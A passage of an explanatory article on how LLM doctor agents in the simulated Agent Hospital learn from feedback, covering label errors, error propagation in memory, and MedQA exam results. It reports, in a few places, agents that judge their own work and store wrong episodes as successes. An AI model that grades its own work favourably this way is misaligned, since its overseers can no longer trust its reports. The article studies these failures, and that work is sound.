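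u(1 − e) / [u(1 − e) + e(1 − u)]

As the agent improves, label errors make up a larger share of the marked failures it reflects on. When its error rate falls to 2%, the same as the label error rate, half of those failures are label errors.

At Version 3's average scores, if 2% of labels were wrong and the other assumptions held, label errors would account for about 7% of the marked failures before training and 41% afterwards. The true shares could be much lower, because nobody has measured the label error rate, and an agent that had learned to reproduce the wrong labels would have fewer of these failures.

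The admission check may filter out some of the bad lessons, because a new rule may not be enough to change the agent's first answer when the file clearly supports it. If the check admitted 80% of the rules from real mistakes but only 40% of those from label errors, the agent that errs on 5% of patients would keep about 39 good rules and 8 bad ones per 1,000 patients. The share of bad rules would fall from 28% to 16%. The check offers no such protection if the rules name the reference answer and the agent follows them.

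In one study outside medicine, many apparent failures came from bad labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe what internal features of a language model represent, and people examined 100 descriptions that an LLM judge had scored as failures. Only 27% were errors by the model under test. Poor reference labels explained 43.5% and mistakes by the judge another 11%, while the rest were cases with too little evidence to predict well. Those reference labels came from a language model, as Agent Hospital's patient files do, but the task is too different for the percentages to apply to Agent Hospital.

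Developers could avoid the problem by storing only successes, but they would lose useful lessons. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, built a diagnostic agent called DxEvolve that learns from real records of patients with acute abdominal pain. For patients whom DxEvolve diagnosed correctly and a baseline system did not, lessons from past failures were over-represented among the lessons DxEvolve retrieved. This doesn't prove that those lessons caused the improvement, but it is a reason to check lessons from failures more carefully before giving them up.

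### Other ways to check a lesson

Checks on whether a lesson is true seem to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works and finds more attention to storing and retrieving information than to governing or removing it. It calls validation "the missing gate". In Zhang's MedEvoEval, the manager holds the reference diagnosis and can also write short rules for the doctor agent's memory, so here too the rule-writer has seen the answer.

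Another option is to do without a reference answer. *MedZERO* (2026) describes a system that takes this approach because storing every self-generated fact could reinforce errors. One model writes medical questions and another attempts each question nine times. If 30% to 80% of the usable answers agree, the software keeps the question and permanently stores the medical facts that came with it. A wrong answer key can't distort this process, but the answers can agree and still be wrong, and a question of suitable difficulty can come with a false fact.

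A system can also keep evaluating a rule after storing it. *GSEM* (2026) gives each clinical lesson a reliability score between 0 and 1, and *LiSA* (2026), which covers safety rules for AI systems, holds back broad rules until enough evidence supports them. This should help against isolated label errors, because a false rule will lead to wrong answers on correctly labelled patients, and those answers count as evidence against it. It helps less if the generator keeps making the same mistake, because each new mislabelled patient then counts as evidence for the rule.

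Better references would help more directly. *Learning from Expert-Corrected Misdiagnoses* (2026) uses cases from traditional Chinese medicine in which a first treatment failed and an expert physician then revised the diagnosis. The expert could also be wrong, but the revised diagnosis draws on a real patient's response to treatment, which Agent Hospital's labels do not.

Clinicians can also review the rules. In *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent*, Li, Du and Guo (2026) had a physician rate their agent's rules and reasoning from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.9 for clinical correctness, 4.2 for overall trust and 2.6 for relevance to the patient. The low relevance score is partly a result of the design, since the rules are meant to apply to other patients. The 3.9 average suggests that most of the advice was sound, but it doesn't show how many rules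 were wrong, and one physician's ratings can't show how much doctors would disagree.

A reviewer with little time could start with the failures for which the agent found no rule that worked. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses a similar signal on subjective tasks such as judging whether a text is harmful. The researchers show a model an example with its label, ask it to give the label back, and treat a different answer as a sign that the label may be wrong. In Agent Hospital, if an agent keeps diagnosing COVID-19 after reading a rule in favour of a cold, that may likewise be a sign that the label is wrong.

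Yang and colleagues' software instead stores such cases, retrieves similar ones and asks the model for a rule that covers several at once. This helps when the labels are right. Without it, accuracy on questions about age stereotypes fell from 92.1% to 88.8%. But it also gives the model another chance to find a rule that fits wrong labels. A clinician who read these files first would catch some of the errors, but not those for which the agent had already written a persuasive false rule.

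## Whether errors in memory reinforce themselves

Suppose the doctor agent has stored the invented rule that a positive COVID-19 test does not exclude a common cold. The next patient has COVID-19, the software retrieves the rule, and the agent diagnoses a cold. This is error propagation, in which a stored error affects a later decision because the software retrieved it.

The agent may then write another rule from the record of that visit, repeating the same mistake in different words. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. The error becomes harder to remove, because deleting the original rule leaves the newer one in place.

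Even if wrong entries in memory lead to new ones, the agent won't necessarily get steadily worse. The share of wrong entries may rise for a while and then level off, depending on how many new errors the old ones produce.

### How far errors can build up

A simple model makes the difference clear. Let u now stand for the share of new entries that are wrong for any reason outside memory, such as a mislabelled file or a grading mistake. Let w be the share of wrong entries from the previous round of training. The strength of the loop, s, is the share of new entries that memory would spoil if every earlier entry were wrong. The wrong share in the next round is then

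w_next = u + s·w

If s is below 1, the wrong share settles where one round no longer differs from the next:

w = u / (1 − s)

The table shows this for an invented u of 3%. Its last column assumes developers then remove every outside cause of error, so only old mistakes produce new ones.

| Strength of the loop, s | Share of wrong entries in the long run | Rounds until it falls below 1% after the repair |
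|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 33 |

The formula counts an entry twice if it is wrong for both reasons. Correcting for this lowers the 30% to about 24% and hardly changes the 6%. If s reaches 1, the simple formula has no stable level, and errors keep accumulating even if the outside source is tiny.

Wang and colleagues break the loop into three steps. The agent writes a new rule from records that a bad rule influenced, the new rule is also bad, and the software stores it. If these steps had probabilities of 40%, 50% and 80% (invented figures), 16% of attempts to write a rule would add a bad rule influenced by an earlier bad one. A remedy can work on any of the three steps. Nobody seems to have measured s for a doctor agent, but the source of the verdict gives some idea of how large it can be.

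### When the answer is fixed in advance

In Agent Hospital, the doctor agent's memory cannot change a patient's label, which limits how far errors in memory can reinforce themselves. A wrong diagnosis can enter the case base only if the patient's file is mislabelled. If 30 of 1,000 files were mislabelled, at most 30 wrong diagnoses could enter, however bad the agent's memory was. When a bad rule misleads the agent about one of the other 970 patients, the software marks the answer wrong and prompts the agent for a rule that leads to the right one.

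Memory can still affect whether the mislabelled files become worked examples. If the false rule about COVID-19 tests leads the agent to diagnose a cold in the patient with the severe "cold", the software stores the case as a worked example, which then supports the rule. The rule can gain supporting cases this way only as fast as the generator produces such files.

The experience base has no comparable limit, because a rule with bad reasoning can pass the admission check. During reflection, the model's input includes its own earlier answer, which an older rule may have shaped. A false premise in that answer can carry over into the new rule. For rules, s could therefore be above zero even with a perfect answer key.

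A fixed key also doesn't protect against misconceptions that the generator and the doctor agent share. In version 1, GPT-3.5 both wrote the patients and played the doctor. If it wrongly associated a symptom with a disease, it could write the symptom into the files, use it to make the diagnosis and accept a rule that recommended using it. Even without a loop, this error recurs each time the generator writes such a patient. In the model, the error raises u, and treating more simulated patients won't lower u.

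### When the agent judges its own work

Many agents outside medicine have no answer key and judge their own success, so memory can influence both the answer and the verdict. For example, a doctor agent without an answer key might have a rule in memory that hyperthyroidism can occur despite normal thyroid tests. It could diagnose the disease in a patient with normal tests, use the same rule to judge the diagnosis correct, and store the case as a success. With no outside feedback to contradict that verdict, s could come close to 1 or exceed it.

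*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) summarises two studies of errors in agents' memory. Asadolahi and colleagues (2026) found that agents that assign their own rewards overvalue wrong episodes and then reuse them. Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the evaluator's mistakes put false memories into the store, and that the benefit of memory varied considerably between repeated runs and with the order of the tasks.

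### Agents copy what they retrieve

The experiments on errors in agent memory use agents that steer cars, shop online, serve customers or look for objects in a simulated house. The closest to medicine is an agent that writes database queries about hospital patients, but it doesn't diagnose anyone. The percentages therefore don't apply to doctor agents. The mechanism is similar, though, because in both kinds of agent the model's weights stay fixed and the software retrieves text from similar past tasks.

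*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of adding to memory, using the agent that queries hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and started with 100 or 180 examples.

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
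|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt gave worse results than storing nothing, though only slightly worse for network attacks. For driving, even storing only the attempts that a language model had approved made the agent worse. Agent Hospital's case base uses the most successful policy, which is to keep only answers that match the answer key, but its advantage depends on the key being right.

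The agents tended to copy stored outputs, and they copied more closely when the new task was more similar to the stored one. To test how copied errors affected performance, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving experiment with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The original agent did worse than this error-free version. The gap widened over time when the agent stored every attempt or only those the language model had approved, but it eventually closed when the agent stored only attempts close to the correct path.

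They also added random errors to the driving agent's starting memory and prevented it from storing new entries. Its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. The errors therefore affected later tasks without being copied into new entries.

### Lessons from bad luck

A doctor agent that sensibly diagnoses influenza A in an ambiguous case will sometimes be wrong and have to write a lesson about it. Nakayashiki's experiment measures how such a lesson affects the next decision.

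He set up 256 invented situations in which an agent regularly performs a task with one of two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its previous runs and the worse one in 50–70%. In the key condition, the agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A language model wrote a lesson from this failure, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model received the lesson, the complete success record and the result of the last run, and chose a tool for the next run.

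Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% both with an irrelevant note in place of the lesson and with a lesson written after a success. Every session had the success record, which still clearly favoured the better tool, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools.

The models differed widely from this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39.1% of cases after reading the lesson. The effect was about 4 percentage points instead of 18 when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a fault, so not all of the 11.6% are clear mistakes.

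Lucky successes did little harm. When the worse tool succeeded by chance, the fresh session chose it in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason for the difference between lucky successes and unlucky failures is that ReasoningBank's instruction for failures has the model explain what went wrong and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something should change. Agent Hospital's reflection step presupposes this too.

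### New lessons from old mistakes

Nakayashiki's agents read one lesson and made one choice, so their results can't show whether errors in one lesson lead to errors in later ones. To find out, researchers have to follow the lessons that an agent writes after reading earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues did this with agents that performed household tasks, bought products online and ran simple science experiments, all in simulation. Each agent practised on 500 tasks in ten rounds. The researchers flagged a stored rule if the agent's success rate on new tasks was at least 5 percentage points lower when it retrieved the rule than when it didn't. They also recorded which older rules the agent had seen during the attempts it used to write each new one.

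In most of the six settings examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. Errors passed from one rule to another would produce this pattern, but so could difficult tasks. If the same family of rules is repeatedly retrieved for a hard kind of task, all of them will have low success rates, whether or not any is wrong. The published figures also omit the number of rules in each group, so the 55-point difference could be based on a small number of rules.

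*Honest Lying* shows more clearly what a repeated false lesson contains. It uses logs from agents that ran on an old model, GPT-3.5, and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks. After a failure, the agent wrote a reflection and read it before trying again. In 16 of the 50 tasks that led to any reflections, at least half of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to find. One agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, and all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although each new attempt began with the correct instructions.

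The researchers then reran the 16 tasks, erasing the memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory now took one each, so the false reflections had probably delayed their solution. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. The comparison is imperfect, because the original logs list several of those 14 as eventually solved with memory, one after only two attempts.

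These agents learned only that they had failed. The doctor agent in Agent Hospital also learns the reference diagnosis, so it is unlikely to spend 14 visits pursuing the wrong disease in the same patient. But the feedback doesn't identify which symptom or test result it misread, so the agent has to supply that part of the lesson itself.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied hindsight in patient records) measures how often agents store their own mistakes as advice, a problem it calls the self-confirmation trap. In its example, an airline's rules forbid paying for a changed reservation with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay this way, the system refuses, and the agent concludes that it should have done the steps in a different order. The lesson it stores recommends the forbidden payment again.

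The researchers had people check lessons from simulated retail customer service without knowing which method had produced them. When an agent simply reflected on its own attempt, 22% of its stored lessons contained such a trap. All of these tasks had at least one failed attempt, so the rate would probably be lower across tasks in general.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of one bad lesson. They chose new tasks for which the software retrieved a confirmed trap, then ran the tasks with the lesson unchanged, removed, or corrected.

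| The bad lesson (60 runs each) | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Removing the lesson cut repetitions of the error by 20 percentage points, so the lesson clearly influenced the agent. But the agent made the same error in 30% of runs without the lesson, so its own tendencies also contributed. A model that tends to make a mistake will probably make it again after developers clean its memory, and could then write the bad lesson again. Correcting the lesson worked better than removing it because the corrected lesson advised the agent against the error.

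### Evidence from simulated hospitals

No medical study appears to have deliberately given a doctor agent wrong verdicts, or planted false lessons in its memory, then tracked what it stored next. The medical evidence comes from ordinary training runs, in which nobody knows which memory entries are wrong.

The most suggestive case is the temporary drop in the Agent Hospital cardiology agent's accuracy between 12,000 and 14,000 patients. Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that a batch of bad entries could have caused it. The recovery would fit a loop with s below 1, in which later patients with correct labels gradually counteract the damage.

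Other explanations also fit the data. As memory grows, the software may retrieve different cases for the same patient, and some may be less useful even if they are accurate. Chance also affects the curve. If each point comes from 200 patients, an accuracy near 90% can easily be off by 4 percentage points in either direction. Li and colleagues could test their explanation by removing the entries added during those 2,000 patients and measuring accuracy again.

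In Zhang's MedEvoEval, a doctor agent went through the same 500 cases once without memory and then three times while its memory grew. The share of fully correct diagnoses rose from 9.2% without memory to 13.6%, 27.6% and 34.2% in the three passes with memory. Most of this gain came in the second and third of these passes, so the agent may have been using lessons written earlier about the same patients.

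The test on 200 new cases is more informative. The share of correct diagnoses was 29.5% with the mature memory and 26.0% without memory, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined score rose by 0.0483, which was statistically significant. About 0.018 of that gain came from needing fewer steps, and most of the rest came from higher scores for the diagnosis, evidence and treatment plan. On their own, those quality scores did not improve significantly after correction for multiple tests.

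By then, the memory contained 312 successful experiences, 1,188 corrective ones and 3,000 short rules, all from 1,500 verdicts. At the error rate of about 8% suggested by the physicians' audit, roughly 120 of those verdicts would have been misleading. If so, the memory still helped overall despite them, which is some evidence against a rapid collapse, though a cleaner memory might have helped more.

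Scores also fell towards the end of each pass through the 500 cases. In the last pass, the average quality score fell from 0.487 over the first 100 cases to 0.384 over the last 100. This was probably because the later cases were harder, not because errors accumulated, since the score also fell without memory, from 0.318 to 0.231.

Zhang tested more directly whether later lessons damage earlier abilities. After finishing all ten stages of training, the agent returned to 450 cases from the first nine. Its average quality score was 0.009 lower than when it had first reached those stages, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.034 to a gain of 0.017. A large decline is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

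The agent kept writing to its memory during the test on new cases, so a lesson from one test patient could help or mislead it with the next. Zhang also ran a control on 100 cases with a frozen memory, which prevents this. In that control, when the software retrieved relevant rules, they made up about 16% of the text in the doctor agent's prompts. But the control can't show whether errors in memory lead to new ones, because the agent writes no new rules.

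### Whether correct entries outvote wrong ones

Li and colleagues' expectation that good experience will outweigh bad is most plausible for scattered label errors in the case base. If 5% of the stored diagnoses were wrong, independently of one another, the chance that at least two of the three retrieved cases were wrong would be

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Because the software retrieves records by their similarity to a new patient, it tends to retrieve similar errors together. These could mislead a doctor agent that follows the majority of the retrieved records, though such an agent would otherwise rarely be misled.

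Wrong labels do more harm when they are concentrated among similar cases, as the severe colds in version 1 illustrate. Suppose half of the 418 severe colds in the training set were written like severe COVID-19 and entered the case base labelled "cold". These 209 cases would be only 2% of the 10,000 patients. If they were spread at random, two or more of three retrieved cases would be mislabelled about 0.1% of the time. But a new patient with severe COVID-19 would retrieve cases from a much smaller group, made up of the 209 mislabelled colds and about 417 correctly labelled cases of severe COVID-19. Since a third of that group would be mislabelled, two or more of the three retrieved cases would be mislabelled about 26% of the time.

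The argument is even weaker for rules, because they are rarely about the same question. Two sound rules about a patient's age and rash don't contradict a false one about thyroid tests, so the agent may follow the false rule even though most of what it retrieved is accurate.

In a separate test of two memory systems, Zhu and colleagues varied how many lessons the agent retrieved. The agent completed 78.1% of tasks with no lessons. It completed 82.5% with one lesson from ReasoningBank, 81.0% with two and 79.3% with three, so most of the benefit disappeared as it read more. With a memory that the researchers had screened more carefully, success rose from 86.0% with one lesson to 87.5% with two and 88.6% with three. The additional ReasoningBank lessons may have been irrelevant rather than wrong, but they evidently did not correct one another.

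### Ways to repair a faulty memory

Developers can change how the agent writes lessons. Nakayashiki added a note telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction for both successes and failures, which allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither instruction worked for every model, and he did not test whether they also stop agents from learning when a tool really has broken.

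This remedy would suit a doctor agent that reasonably guessed influenza A. The model could conclude that its reasoning was sound and that no new rule was needed. Agent Hospital's admission check would not prevent this, because a lesson that doesn't change the answer fails the retest and never enters the experience base.

Better information about the failure also helps. In *Honest Lying*, a program copied the failed action and the environment's response from the log into the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and far fewer reflections repeated earlier ones. But an accurate memory can't make up for an ability the model lacks. The agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, and a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, solved only two even though it named the right object every time without this help.

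Screening lessons before storage can remove many bad ones. Zhu and colleagues had two different models attempt each task twice. A third model compared the four attempts and proposed lessons. The software stored a lesson only if the first two models both approved it. Of the stored lessons, 5% contained a self-confirmation trap, compared with 22% when an agent reflected alone.

In a separate check, 80% of the proposed lessons were correct. Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson raised this to 96.5%, rejecting 88% of the wrong lessons but also 18% of the correct ones. On their own, the two reviewers rejected 60% and 68% of the wrong lessons. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of the wrong lessons, close to the actual 12%. The two models' mistakes therefore seem to have been nearly independent on this task. Mistakes might overlap much more between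 two copies of the same model, or between different models on a medical question where their training texts are wrong.

Screening also improved the agent's work. On new tasks, its success rate was 76.4% without memory, 76.5% with lessons from simple self-reflection, and 85.1% with screened lessons, although the additional attempts and the third model probably also contributed to the last increase.

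A more radical remedy is to stop storing rules. Wang and colleagues' agent keeps records of what it did and whether it succeeded. For a new task, it can write advice based on similar records, use the advice once and discard it. This raised success rates in all four settings they tested, compared with storing the advice. The gain was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, from 26.7% to 54.7%, and smallest for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, from 92.7% to 96.0%.

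Part of the gain may have come from advice that suited the task better, rather than from fewer errors. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 screened each new rule before storage. Screening raised the success rate of an ordinary rule memory on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened rules to the agent that discards its advice lowered that agent's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Evidently, even rules that pass a review can do harm when the agent applies them to the wrong task.

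For Agent Hospital, this design would mean keeping past cases and writing rules only for the current patient. That would stop a badly worded rule from reaching thousands of later patients, but a wrong label would remain in its stored case, and the agent could derive the same false rule from it again.

Developers can also delete entries with a poor record. Xiong and colleagues removed examples that had repeatedly led to bad results. When they judged those results against the correct answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% for hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model's mistakes caused useful examples to be deleted.

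Deleting a bad rule does not remove later rules that the agent wrote under its influence. Agent Hospital saves the original question with each rule, so a developer who corrects a patient's label can find the rule written from that patient. Finding the later rules that may have inherited the mistake also requires a record of which rules were in the prompt at each visit, like the one Wang and colleagues kept for their analysis.

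## What exam scores and hospital use show about the feedback

Nobody has directly measured how often Agent Hospital's verdicts mislead the doctor agent, but exam results offer an indirect check. Li and colleagues report that the agent does better on exam questions written by people after training on simulated patients. If the verdicts were badly wrong, the agent would have learned bad medicine, which would not help it answer these questions.

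This is the best available defence of simulated feedback. It depends on the assumptions that practice on simulated patients caused the improvement and that badly wrong verdicts would have prevented it.

### Results on exam questions

The questions come from the US part of MedQA, whose test set has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For version 1, Li and colleagues used only the 72 that GPT-3.5 had selected as relevant to the hospital's respiratory diseases. With GPT-4 as its language model, the evolved agent answered 67 correctly (93.06%). MedAgents, in which several models discuss a question as specialists, got 66 right, and Medprompt, which adds similar solved questions to the prompt, got 65.

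Version 3 covers the whole test set. In the table, "chain of thought" means that the model reasons step by step before answering.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.29% | 78.16% | 88.22% | 95.05% |
| Chain of thought | 64.02% | 83.11% | 90.42% | not reported |
| Medprompt | 73.76% | 89.47% | 91.52% | 95.36% |
| Evolved agent | 74.31% | 89.71% | 92.22% | 96.15% |

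With GPT-4o, the evolved agent answered 51 more questions correctly than the model did alone, which is far too many to be chance. But chain of thought, which needs no memory, also improved on the model alone, by 28 questions.

The evolved agent's lead over Medprompt is only nine questions. If the evolved agent got 20 questions right that Medprompt missed, and Medprompt got 11 right that the evolved agent missed (invented figures that fit this lead), a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evolved agent also led with the other three models, by three to ten questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation. However, all four comparisons use the same questions, so they aren't independent.

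The choice of settings may also have helped. Li and colleagues tried seven combinations of retrieved cases and rules on MedQA with GPT-4o, and 92.22% was the best result. Three combinations beat Medprompt's score, two equalled it and two fell below it. They mention pilot experiments but don't say which questions those experiments used. In version 1, they stopped training at 8,000 simulated patients because the agent had by then beaten every competing method, so they based the stopping point partly on exam results.

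These scores were strong for their time, but current models reach them without special memory. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave models only the question and its options. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86% at a low reasoning setting, answering nine more questions correctly than the evolved agent with o1-preview. Vals AI, which tests language models, ranked o1, the full version of o1-preview, first on its *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026 with 96.52%. It no longer runs this exam on new models because scores have levelled off near the top.

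### Treating patients or reading

The doctor agent learns both from patients and from multiple-choice questions that a language model writes from medical documents. Answering these questions resembles exam preparation much more than treating Kenneth Morgan's shingles does.

Version 3 includes two worked examples from MedQA, one about an overactive thyroid and one about a forgetful man who keeps falling. Each includes two of the retrieved cases, and all four cases are exam-style questions with four options. One is about the most common cause of an overactive thyroid, which is general knowledge rather than any of the three tasks the agent performs for simulated patients. The retrieved rules, however, read like reflections on particular patients.

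To find out what each memory store contributes, Li and colleagues ran the agent with only one of them.

| Memory in use | Version 1, GPT-4 (72 questions) | Version 3, GPT-4 (1,273 questions) | Version 3, GPT-4o (1,273 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither store (chain of thought) | 86.11% | 83.11% | 90.42% |
| Case base only | 91.67% | 87.75% | 90.65% |
| Experience base only | 90.28% | 87.75% | 91.36% |
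| Both | 93.06% | 89.71% | 92.22% |

Only version 1 clearly separates the effect of simulated patients from the effect of reading. For the exam, its case base held only questions from documents, while its experience base held rules learned from mistakes with simulated patients. Reading alone raised the score from 62 to 66 correct answers, and the rules alone raised it to 65. Using both gave one more correct answer than reading alone with GPT-4, and two more with GPT-3.5. On 72 questions, such differences could easily be due to chance.

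The version 3 results are more favourable to simulated practice. With GPT-4o, the agent answered 12 more questions correctly using rules alone than using chain of thought, and three more using the case base alone. If the rules came from patients, practising on those patients taught the agent something useful for the exam. But version 3 describes a case base that mixes patients with document questions, and it doesn't specify which of the two the agent used in this test. The software also tested the rules on questions from medical documents before storing them, so the rules depend partly on those documents too.

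Results by department also suggest that reading helps. The evolved agent beat both chain of thought and Medprompt in all eight departments that Li and colleagues chart. Two of these, preventive medicine and internal medicine, have no patients in Agent Hospital, and their doctor agents learn only by reading. Patients from other departments could have contributed to these two results only if the agents shared their memories.

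Version 3 reports two different scores for the same setup, which is another reason not to rely on small differences. When the researchers added MedQA's own training questions to the case base, GPT-4 scored 91.20% in the main results but 90.50% in the chart of memory tests. The gap is nine questions, the same as the evolved agent's lead over Medprompt with GPT-4o. If the two figures come from separate runs, repeating a run can change the score by as much as that lead.

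### More patients, higher scores

The most direct evidence that simulated practice helps is that the agent's exam scores rise as it treats more patients. In version 1, the GPT-4 agent's score rose from 86.11% with no patients to 93.06% after 8,000, and the GPT-3.5 agent's rose from 73.61% to 84.72%.

However, the starting scores come from plain chain of thought, without the questions from documents. Li and colleagues write that the agent retrieved two such questions throughout this experiment. The fair starting point is therefore the score with these questions but no patients, which can be found in the results of the memory tests.

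| Correct answers out of 72 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No patients, no reading (published starting point) | 53 | 62 |
| No patients, with reading | 59 | 66 |
| 2,000 patients, with reading | 57 | 66 |
| 4,000 patients, with reading | 56 | 64 |
| 6,000 patients, with reading | 59 | 65 |
| 8,000 patients, with reading | 61 | 67 |

From this starting point, rules from the first 6,000 patients brought no improvement with either model, and after 4,000 patients both scored worse. Scores then rose, ending one or two questions above the result from reading alone. Li and colleagues suggest that unhelpful lessons and a mix of cases that differed from the exam's caused the drop between 2,000 and 4,000 patients. That may be right, but with so few questions, neither the drop nor the recovery is firm evidence of a real change.

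Version 3 follows the respiratory agent through 50,000 patients. Its accuracy on simulated patients and on respiratory questions from MedQA generally rises together. This result is harder to dismiss because a steady rise over so many patients is unlikely to be an accident. If the agent had finished its reading beforehand, the rise would have to come from treating patients. But doctor agents in Agent Hospital read between shifts, so the number of document questions may have grown too. Li and colleagues don't say whether they held it constant.

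So simulated practice probably helps somewhat on the exam, but the published results don't show how much of the gain it explains.

### What wrong verdicts would do to the score

Even if practice with patients caused the whole gain, many verdicts could still have been wrong. An exam score shows only the net effect of the agent's memory, which can lead to right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others. The 51 extra correct answers with GPT-4o could mean that the agent corrected 51 mistakes and made no new ones, or that it corrected 91 and made 40 new ones. Comparing the answers question by question would distinguish these cases, but Li and colleagues report only totals.

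The underlying model also limits the damage from false rules. GPT-4o answered 88.22% of the questions correctly without help, and its answers can depart from a retrieved rule that contradicts its training. A false rule about COVID-19 tests can lower the score only if the software retrieves it for an exam question.

Some of the simulation's faults would hardly affect an exam score. Diseases don't appear at their real frequencies in Agent Hospital's patients or in exam questions, so an agent that learned to expect rare diseases too often could do well on the exam and badly in a clinic. The exam also supplies all the findings in one paragraph, so it doesn't test whether the agent asks the right questions or orders the right tests.

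Exam questions also help models by listing four possible answers, one of which is certain to be right. There is no such list when a patient arrives. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested language models on medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them, and the two models specialised for medicine had the largest falls. Part of the drop is probably due to the questions themselves, since some are too vague to answer without options.

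A good exam score makes it unlikely that most of the verdicts were misleading, because the rules from patients would then probably have lowered the score instead of raising it. The score is much weaker evidence against an error rate of around 10%, because a memory can help overall while containing many wrong lessons, as MedEvoEval's may have done.

### Errors in the exam itself

MedQA also has an answer key, but some of its questions are faulty, including the one about the forgetful man. He is 67, has a bruise on his temple and weakness in one leg, and his memory has worsened with each fall. The question includes the sentence "A CT scan of the head is shown", but the models received only the text.

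With both chain of thought and Medprompt, GPT-4o's answers pointed to a possible subdural haematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull). They recommended surgery or an assessment for it, neither of which was among the options. The evolved agent diagnosed vascular dementia and chose cognitive training, which matched the answer key. Li and colleagues present the suspicion of bleeding as a critical error. But given the falls and the bruise, a doctor who couldn't see the scan would want to rule out bleeding before recommending cognitive training, so the evolved agent's answer was not clearly the safer one.

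Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the 1,273 questions (8.5%) because they might lack an image, but did not check whether each image was necessary. GPT-6.1 Sol got only 40 questions wrong in the whole test, so many of the flagged questions must be answerable from the text or the options. In *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, a practising physician gives examples of MedQA questions that nobody can answer as written. One depends on a missing electrocardiogram, and another refers to a summary that isn't there.

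The key's own error rate is harder to establish. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians assessed GPT-4's answers to 319 MedQA questions without seeing the key. In 97 cases (30%), neither of two clinicians arrived at the key's answer. The researchers had chosen questions that were difficult for GPT-4, so the share for MedQA as a whole is probably much lower. The clinicians may also have been wrong, or have followed British practice where the exam expected American.

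*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), a paper on Google's medical models, describes a better procedure. US physicians first answered each question without the answer key and noted any missing information. They then saw the key and said whether they would change their answer. This order reduces the bias from knowing the official answer, and the same procedure would suit Agent Hospital's patient files.

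Agreement among models can also identify questions worth checking. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for questions that all twelve of their main models got wrong and on which at least eight chose the same wrong answer. Some of these questions may have a faulty answer key, but the models may instead share a misconception.

Errors in the answer key affect every method on the list, so they don't explain why the evolved agent beat Medprompt, but they make scores above 95% hard to interpret. With o1-preview, the evolved agent disagreed with the key on 49 questions, and some of its answers to those questions may have been medically correct.

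### Learning from real patients instead

DxEvolve, the agent that Ren and colleagues built, provides a cleaner test of whether stored lessons carry over. It wrote its lessons from the records of 2,000 real patients at a Boston hospital who had acute abdominal pain from one of four conditions, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. It had to request examinations and tests step by step before naming the disease.

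Ren and colleagues tested the agent on 400 other patients from the same hospital and on 293 patients from the Chinese PLA General Hospital. They also ran it without its stored lessons, which separates the effect of the lessons from the effect of its better working procedure.

| Patients | Gain over an existing diagnostic system | Part of the gain from stored lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, new patients | 11.2 points | 9.1 points |
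| Chinese hospital, diseases covered in training | 10.2 points | 5.0 points |
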